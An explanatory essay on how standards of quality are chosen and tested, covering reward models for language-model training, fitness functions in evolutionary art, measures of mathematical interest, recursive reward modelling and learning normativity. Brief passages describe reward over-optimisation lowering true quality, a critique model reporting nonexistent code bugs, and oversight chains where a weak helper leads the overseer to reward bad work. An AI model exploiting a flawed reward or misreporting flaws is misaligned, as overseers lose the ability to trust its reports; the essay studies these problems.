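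In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues took true scores from a gold model and trained a small language model with each of six other reward models. One of the six ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. The other five ranked between 59% and 66% of the learner's own pairs correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. The perfectly accurate model improved the learner's true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training questions, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the learner's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is generally bad, because there were only six reward models and the researchers built one of them to be accurate and unhelpful.

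At first, training on some of the less accurate reward models even worked better than training on the true scores. With longer training, this advantage disappeared and true quality could fall, as in other cases of over-optimisation. But if a developer only wants to pick the best of several existing answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the differences between its scores.

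A reward model may also separate one language model's answers well and another's badly. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the reward model that worked best varied from one language model to another. This is another reason a benchmark score may not predict the results of training. Developers can also change the training questions instead of the reward model. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that leave out questions the language model almost always or almost never gets right, since all its answers to each such question would score about the same.

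### Birkhoff's formula for beauty

People who breed pictures often don't have an accurate standard even for finished works. Bezruczko (2019), in *Psychometric Equating Methods Ease Fitness Function Dilemma in Generative Art*, discusses what researchers call the "fitness bottleneck": programs can produce pictures quickly, but judging them still takes people a lot of time and money. Johnson, in *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, surveyed papers published between 2003 and 2011 to see what artists and programmers did about it. Some papers used more than one approach:

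| Source of the fitness score | Papers |
|---|---|
| A fixed aesthetic measure | 29 |
| A person's choices or reactions | 27 |
| Existing works used as examples or targets | 20 |
| Interactions within a simulated world | 18 |
| Artificial critics that learn during the search | 7 |

The best-known fixed measure is much older than computer art. In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), the American mathematician George Birkhoff proposed that

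M = O / C

where M is the aesthetic value of an object, O is its order and C is its complexity. For a polygon, C is the number of straight lines needed to contain all its sides, and O is a total of points for regular features. A square with a horizontal base gets 1 point for having matching left and right halves, 1 for being balanced, 2 for looking the same after every quarter turn, and 2 because all its sides are horizontal or vertical. It loses no points for faults such as very sharp angles. Its order is therefore 6 and its complexity is 4, so M is 1.5, the highest value among the 90 polygons that Birkhoff scored. A plus sign with equal arms also has an order of 6, but its twelve sides lie on eight lines, so its value is only 0.75.

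In 1936 the psychologist R. C. Davis found only a weak relation between Birkhoff's values and people's preferences. In the 1940s Hans Eysenck concluded that multiplying order by complexity worked better than dividing. Multiplying reverses the ranking of the two shapes, giving the plus sign 48 and the square 24.

Neither formula would guide the artist's search very well. Using Birkhoff's, a program that bred polygons would move towards the square every night. Using Eysenck's, it could keep raising the score by adding lines, and would end up with shapes far more complicated than any that people had rated.

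More recent measures have not settled the matter. Bezruczko cites a comparison of four automatic measures that found little agreement among them.

Johnson also doubts that a program can always reach a good work through a series of highly rated ones. In most evolutionary systems, a feature survives only if it belongs to a picture that scores well now. A human artist can put aside a shape that doesn't fit and come back to it when the rest of the picture has changed. A formula that rated every finished picture accurately could therefore still be deceptive as a guide for search, just as closeness to the goal is in the maze.

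### Breeding pictures without a goal

On the website Picbreeder, which ran from 2008 until around 2016, people bred pictures without a common goal. They worked much as the artist does, with 15 images at a time, but a user could publish an image she liked and others could continue from it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that users found thousands of interesting images, although the vast majority of possible images were meaningless blobs. It attributes the constant supply of new images to the lack of a single objective.

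*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces an image of a car back to published ancestors that include a face, an eye and a frog. A user who wanted a car would have had no reason to keep the face. The paper also cites earlier research in which a program tried to breed known Picbreeder images by rewarding similarity to them, and failed. Adding a search for variety helped. But another method, which directly adjusts the numbers in a network of fixed structure, reproduced the images well, so whether a score misleads a search depends partly on how the program searches.

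Picbreeder's success is not strong evidence that goals are harmful, because nobody ran a second Picbreeder whose users all had the same goal. Its users also had standards, since each of them picked what she found interesting, but they had no single, fixed standard in common. People can also combine their own choices with novelty search. Woolley and Stanley proposed this for a deceptive maze, where a person picks whichever behaviour looks interesting.

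### Models as aesthetic judges

Earle and colleagues repeated Picbreeder, replacing people with vision-language models, the same kind of model used for the artist's two substitutes. Ten copies of a model worked at once, choosing parents, publishing images and rating each other's work. At first the copies published quickly and stopped, so the researchers made every session last 20 generations, close to the human average.

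The models produced some recognisable images, but Earle and colleagues thought the images people made were more varied and evocative. People made larger changes between one published image and the next, and their final images were sharper. The models also bred a car, but its ancestors included related objects such as a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. This comparison relies mainly on the researchers' own impressions, and they knew which images came from people.

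Their measurements show how hard the difference is to quantify. One measure of visual variety gave 0.614 when the models made all the choices and 0.610 when the choices were random. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised it to 0.665, but more nondescript and noisy images spread through the collection. As in the maze without outer walls, variety could increase without producing more of what anyone wanted.

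Krol and McCormack compared the two models that stand in for the artist with a real artist's ranking of 100 abstract line drawings. The correlation was 0.79 for the model that scores each drawing and 0.80 for the one that compares them in pairs, while four older measures of complexity had correlations between 0.06 and 0.43. But neither model's top five included any of the artist's top five. Their top tens shared about one drawing with hers, and their top twenties about nine. The 100 drawings included many random messes, so much of the correlation may come from separating messes from orderly designs. A search soon eliminates the messes and then has to choose among the orderly designs.

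The artist in the study preferred breeding with the model that compares pairs because it followed instructions better, and the search found several designs that might be useful. But after several generations the drawings often became dark and dense, and telling the model to avoid this did not fully prevent it. This was one artist's experience with one drawing program, but it shows that a model can agree well with someone's overall ranking and still lead a search away from what that person likes.

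It can also be unclear what such a model is selecting for. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, had a vision-language model choose between simulated creatures and found that different words for the desired quality led to similar creatures. They suggest that the model breaks each word down into several criteria of its own. Another possible explanation is that the model favours the same few visible features whatever the word. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) describes an artwork bred by such a model, with the model's stated reasons saved in every generation so that people can examine them. Those reasons may not be reliable, since Earle and colleagues warn that their models could confuse the positions of images or misdescribe their contents.

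Training a model on one person's taste may work better. McCormack and Lomas (2020), in *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning*, used 1,774 images that Lomas, a computer artist, had scored from 0 to 10. The trained network predicted his scores for images it had not seen with a typical error of about 0.7. That error is impressively small, but the set included 252 empty images, which are presumably easy to score. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, not from a search guided by the network. McCormack and Lomas propose using the network to suggest places to explore and leaving the final judgement to the artist.

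### Interest as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a standard that doesn't mention pictures, cars or any other object. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argues that something is interesting to an observer to the extent that it helps the observer find a shorter description of what it has seen:

interest = length of description before learning − length after learning

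Suppose a program stores pictures made of 1,000 black or white dots, and at first needs one bit, a single 0 or 1, for each dot. It then finds that the right half of one picture mirrors the left, so it can store 500 dots and a rule that takes, say, 20 bits. The description has shrunk from 1,000 bits to 520, so the interest is 480. Random static has zero interest because it needs 1,000 bits however long the program analyses it. An all-black picture also has zero interest if the program can already describe one in a few bits.

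Judging how interesting something is by how much it improves an observer's descriptions avoids a weakness of novelty search, which always counts static as new. It also explains why the same picture can interest a beginner and bore an expert. A search can use this standard without anyone knowing in advance what it will find, by rewarding an agent for seeking out such improvements.

No program can find the shortest description of everything, so in practice the standard's results depend on which patterns a particular program can learn. The agent also has to guess where it will make progress before looking.

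The main difficulty is that a pattern can be easy to learn from and still be worthless. A program could make steady progress for years by studying the number plates in a car park or an endless series of slightly different wallpapers. Someone would have to decide which patterns are worth learning, or let the measure of interest evolve under some further standard. A picture that the artist understands completely would also have no interest by this measure, because she would have nothing left to learn from it, even if she still loved it a year later.

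## What judges the outermost standard?

The artist can judge a formula by her own choices, and her choices by whether she still likes the pictures a year later. She might then ask whether liking a picture a year later is the right thing to want. To answer that she needs a further standard, which she can question in the same way. This is a version of the problem of the criterion, so her questions must go on for ever, lead back to a standard she has already used, or stop at one she accepts without a further test.

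### Tests supplied by the world

In evolution, the outermost standard is survival and reproduction. Hunger and thirst guide an animal much as a reward function guides a program, and animals that are guided badly tend to leave fewer offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, use this idea to define the best reward function as the one that produces the fittest agents. To score a reward function, they put an agent in a randomly chosen environment, let it learn to maximise the reward, and measure its fitness over its lifetime. They average this measure over many such lifetimes.

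In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. A meal relieved its hunger for one step, and its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to its fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which gave different rewards for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was not the same as fitness:

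| Animal's state | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the difference of 0.04 in reward between being hungry with and without thirst mattered most. Every reward function that did better than the best ones based on fitness alone penalised thirst, but if the penalty was too large, the animal drank so much that it ate too little. The most obvious reward function, which rewarded eating and gave zero for everything else, did very poorly.

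A likely reason is that a drink doesn't help the animal eat until several moves later, whereas the penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately. An animal that could plan perfectly would not need the penalty. Sorg, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that designers should choose an agent's rewards by how well the agent then serves the designers' goals.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in boxes, but only in the second half of the animal's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant when a box was half-open. The animal therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

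These experiments count against step 4 of the circle, which says that a person can test a standard only by comparing its scores with what the objects deserve. Someone who tested the reward functions that way would have rejected the best one because it penalised thirst. Singh and colleagues found it by counting the meals the animals ate under each function, without needing to know how a successful animal behaves.

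They did have to decide that meals were what counted. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) removes that decision. Its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent, with mutations, and die of hunger or old age, so no central program has to select the best ones. But the spread of a reward function shows only that it is good at spreading. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors survive and reproduce for a very long time, and it now makes many people ill.

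### Slow tests and fast ones

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* finds the same arrangement in companies, bodies and computer programs. A fast inner standard guides everyday decisions but may be wrong, and a slow outer one, such as death or bankruptcy, eventually removes whatever the inner standard has misled too badly. For example, a company can reward its managers for attracting users, but if the users never bring in money, the company will go bankrupt.

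The outer test is too slow to guide learning by itself. A company makes millions of decisions, and bankruptcy doesn't show which were bad. Branwen describes a program in which 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in teams. During each game, they learned from frequent points for events such as capturing a flag. After a set of matches, the program replaced the agents that lost too often with altered copies of the better ones, including changes to how much they valued each kind of point. An agent that collected points while its team kept losing would eventually be replaced.

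An outer test also has to be hard to switch off. Branwen recounts an attempt to help people who cannot feel pain and so injure themselves without noticing. Designers gave them gloves and socks that warned of heat and pressure, but the wearers ignored the warnings. When the designers added electric shocks, some wearers switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Ordinary pain is much harder to overrule, though it too can be wrong, as in chronic pain.

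Selection produces steady improvement only if the survivors can copy themselves accurately, so Branwen doesn't claim that whatever survives is good. Bacteria can do this, but a successful company usually can't reproduce what made it successful. Cultures rarely die out, and when they do, their remedies are seldom the reason, so the long survival of a traditional medicine is poor evidence that it works.

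The artist could test the formulas herself by saving thirty pictures chosen with each and putting them away unseen, so that familiarity doesn't influence her. A year later, she would judge all sixty. Her verdicts would be too few and too late to guide a search, but enough to show whether one formula is much worse than the other.

### Measures of mathematical interest

Mathematics has no obvious equivalent of bankruptcy. A program can prove true statements all day, and nearly all of them will be dull. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to breed a standard that would tell a program which ideas to develop. It worked as follows:

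1. The program starts with a few definitions, such as zero, one, addition and multiplication.
2. It makes new definitions and conjectures by applying fixed rules to old ones. From "x times z equals y", for example, it can form "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y.
3. A measure of interest, itself a short program, scores each new idea, and the scores influence what the program develops next.
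4. After 60 seconds, the measure gets a point for each idea on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook on number theory.
5. A language model writes new measures by altering the most successful ones, and the process repeats.

The table shows how many ideas on the list the program found on average, starting from basic arithmetic:

| How the program chose what to develop | Ideas found |
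|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 |
| Measures GPT-4o wrote in one attempt (average) | 6.5 |
| Best measure from earlier research, favouring ideas that take few steps to build | 8.6 |
| Bred measures | 22.4 |
| Bred measures with reusable parts | 24.0 |

The reusable parts made no clear difference, since results varied widely between runs and the version with these parts did slightly worse from the other two starting points. Using the bred measures, the program arrived at powers and prime numbers but had trouble finding the textbook's conjectures.

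The list of 180 ideas is an answer key, so the outermost standard relies on answers that are already known. The measure may still be useful for finding new ideas, because it scores an idea by general features and does not contain the list. But Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same list to breed the measures and to evaluate them, so the results don't show that a measure bred on one part of mathematics would work on another. The list also gives no credit for fascinating ideas that the textbook leaves out, so a measure that favoured them would probably score lower than one that favoured the textbook's ideas.

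A better test is to learn from old choices and predict new ones. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this with results that mathematicians single out, such as those listed as the main results of a file in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. A formula based on features of the statement and the proof ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same field 78% of the time. It gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs were long for their statements and drew on several fields. The predictions were much weaker for research papers, where fewer such features are available. But a formula fitted to papers from 2010–2018 predicted which results authors would highlight in papers from 2025 and 2026 just as well as a formula fitted to the recent papers did.

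Gangloff also found that knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions. For definitions, later use gave the right order 68% of the time, while the definitions' own features gave it only 61% of the time. People may be able to judge a theorem as soon as someone has proved it, but may have to wait to see what a definition is good for.

The outermost judges here are mathematicians, whose choices also reflect teaching and convention. *Compression is all you need* (2026) looks for a standard in mathematics itself. It gives a high score for interest to results whose statements are short and whose proofs remain long, even after both are abbreviated as far as possible. The paper acknowledges that this standard fails for a huge family of similar theorems, one for each value of a number k, which all score highly though each is only a curiosity. Nothing in the formula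 reveals this failure. The authors recognised it because they already had an opinion about which theorems matter, so they too were using cases to correct a standard.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) develops Schmidhuber's idea that something is interesting if it helps an observer describe things more briefly. It treats interest as a forecast of how much the observer will shorten their descriptions, and examines when past experience can support such a forecast. An observer can check the forecast later without a list of interesting theorems, but someone still has to decide that shorter descriptions are what matters.

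### Help with evaluation, built in stages

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that a person who cannot evaluate difficult work might train programs to help her, a method they called *recursive reward modelling*. Suppose she wants a program that writes novels, but doesn't have time to read hundreds of drafts. She first trains simpler programs to summarise plots, check grammar and find contradictions, tasks she can judge unaided. She then judges the novels with their help, and the novel-writing program she trains this way may help her judge something harder.

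Researchers at OpenAI tried parts of this. In 2021 they trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then combining the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. The results were usually sensible but were as good as human summaries for only about 5% of the books. In 2022 they found that a model's criticisms helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In 2024 they trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught many mistakes but also reported some that did not exist.

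The experiments with criticism used a single layer of help, so they are weak evidence about a long chain of helpers. The outermost judge in such a chain is the person who trained the first helpers, and everything later depends on what she noticed then. If the program that summarises plots leaves out a character's cruelty, she may reward a novel she would have hated, and then use the program that wrote it to judge others.

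### Leaving every level open to correction

Abram Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes a system in which no level has final authority. He compares the problem to learning a language. Children hear mistakes as well as correct speech, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar for them, but nearly all learn to tell correct usage from incorrect.

The artist's program could have several levels. The first is the formula that scores pictures, which she can correct by saying that one picture is better than another. The second is the method that learns the formula from her choices, which she can correct by saying that her choices after midnight should count for less. The third is a way of choosing between such methods, which she can correct by saying that a good method predicts choices it has not yet seen. After a few levels she will have nothing more to say, so Demski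 wants the levels to share what they learn. For instance, a warning against trusting a pattern found in only three examples makes sense at every level.

He also wants the program to treat her corrections as fallible. She should be able to say that a picture is probably better, and if the program later learns that her screen was faulty one week, it should reinterpret what she told it then. She should be able to criticise both the score and how the program reached it. If it gives good pictures high marks only because their files are large, she should be able to object before it gives a high mark to a large file full of static.

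A supervising program might handle this by learning from her which lines of reasoning are bad and removing similar ones. Demski objects that the supervisor may reason just as badly, and nobody is supervising it. A second supervisor would have the same problem. He therefore wants one system that can judge all of its own reasoning, including the reasoning it uses to judge.

A commenter suggested that this might not be very hard. The system could log its thoughts, and one component could read the log and modify the whole system, occasionally including itself. The component might accidentally disable itself or remove the system's ability to make further improvements, but the commenter thought that people could overcome both dangers. Demski agreed that the problem might not take many years, but said it was unclear how such a system should learn. If the system uses its ideas to evaluate each other,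 how much it trusts an idea may depend on how much it already trusts that same idea. A new observation would also directly change its trust in some ideas, which would then change its trust in the ideas they had been used to evaluate. The usual rules of probability don't cover how to make these changes.

Another commenter thought the main difficulty would be seeing what the system is thinking. Demski replied that the problem would remain even with perfect tools for that. A critic of his earlier account of the idea objected that people judge abstract methods poorly. At the third level, they overlook considerations that would be obvious in a particular case, so a system that learned from them there might get worse. The critic also doubted that a system needs to learn at every level, since a roughly correct understanding of what people want may be enough.

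Demski's own first design had a more basic weakness. It started with a collection of proposals, each with a method for choosing further proposals, and repeated the selection until another round would change nothing. The starting collection determined which of many possible states it settled in. A bad proposal's method could select successors that looked harmless but had hidden faults, and the proposal itself could then disappear before anyone objected to it. The starting collection therefore served as an outermost standard, although nobody had called it one.

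### A condition that names no answers

Demski takes encouragement from *logical induction*, a theory of how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (2016) judges a reasoner by a single condition that doesn't specify which statements are true, and derives many other good properties from that condition.

Suppose that each day the reasoner gives every statement a price between 0 and 1, representing how likely it thinks the statement is. Anyone can buy or sell shares at these prices, and a share pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process keeps proving statements. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but the possible gains grow without limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines the *logical induction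 criterion* as the requirement that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. Roughly, a trader is efficiently computable if a computer can carry out its strategy reasonably fast.

Suppose the reasoner always prices an unproved statement at 0.60 and its denial at 0.60. A trader who sells one share of each receives 1.20. Exactly one share will pay out, and the trader will owe 1 on it, so the trader gains 0.20 and can do the same every day. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to stop making this mistake. It also has to learn from experience. If it keeps pricing the claim that the next digit of π is a 7 at 0.20, and only a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells a share each time will gain an average of 0.10 per share.

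A reasoner can meet this condition. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. *Logical Induction* combines traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. The method works whatever process supplies the proofs, but it is far too slow to use in practice.

The criterion limits only what traders can gain in the long run. The prices on the first million days could be nonsense, since no trader could make more than a finite profit from them. Two reasoners can both satisfy the criterion and disagree today about almost everything. They can also disagree for ever about a statement that the process never proves or disproves.

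It also depends on an outer test, because proofs determine which shares pay. No proof will ever settle whether one of the artist's pictures is better than another, but she could still use part of the idea. If her formula prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she would pay a little for each improvement, somebody could keep charging her to swap one for another until she had no money left. This is a further reason to reject a formula that contradicts itself, though a consistent one may still be bad.

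### Choosing the least costly assumption

Worley (2018) argues in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that people probably cannot remove the circularity. Everyone therefore has to start from some assumptions they cannot justify, and Worley proposes choosing them by considering what would happen if they were false.

His subject is how to build artificial general intelligence that acts in people's interests. A researcher who wrongly rejects a safe design delays the benefits, whereas one who wrongly accepts an unsafe design may cause a catastrophe. Worley therefore prefers assumptions that make the second mistake less likely. One of his examples is whether there are moral facts, which might settle conflicts between people's values:

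- If designers assume that there are and they are wrong, the system may search for them without success, or treat arbitrary claims as moral facts.
- If designers assume that there are none and they are wrong, the system will ignore real moral facts, though it may still pick up their influence from what people value.
- If designers leave the question open when an answer is available, the system may act on it late, but it can still change its mind.

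He recommends leaving the question open. This makes the system harder to design, because the designers still need a way to resolve conflicts between values, but it makes mistakes easier to correct.

The rule works less well in his other example, whether such systems will have minds. Assuming that they won't seems safer, because methods that rely only on a system's program and behaviour should work either way. Worley nevertheless recommends assuming that they will, because he doubts that those methods can succeed. But a system won't have a mind just because those methods are too difficult. If they are, designers may have no method that works, and they would fail to notice this if they assumed that the system had a mind.

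The rule itself is also circular. Worley says that people cannot properly assess how likely these basic assumptions are to be true, but to compare how bad different errors would be, they need beliefs about the consequences and a standard for deciding which are worse. The rule may require less, though, because people who disagree about what is best can often agree about what would be a disaster.

The artist cannot prove that her taste will stay the same, or that it will change. If she assumes it may change and keeps every picture her formula rejects, she risks only wasting some disk space. If she assumes it will stay the same and deletes them, she may lose some she would have come to love.
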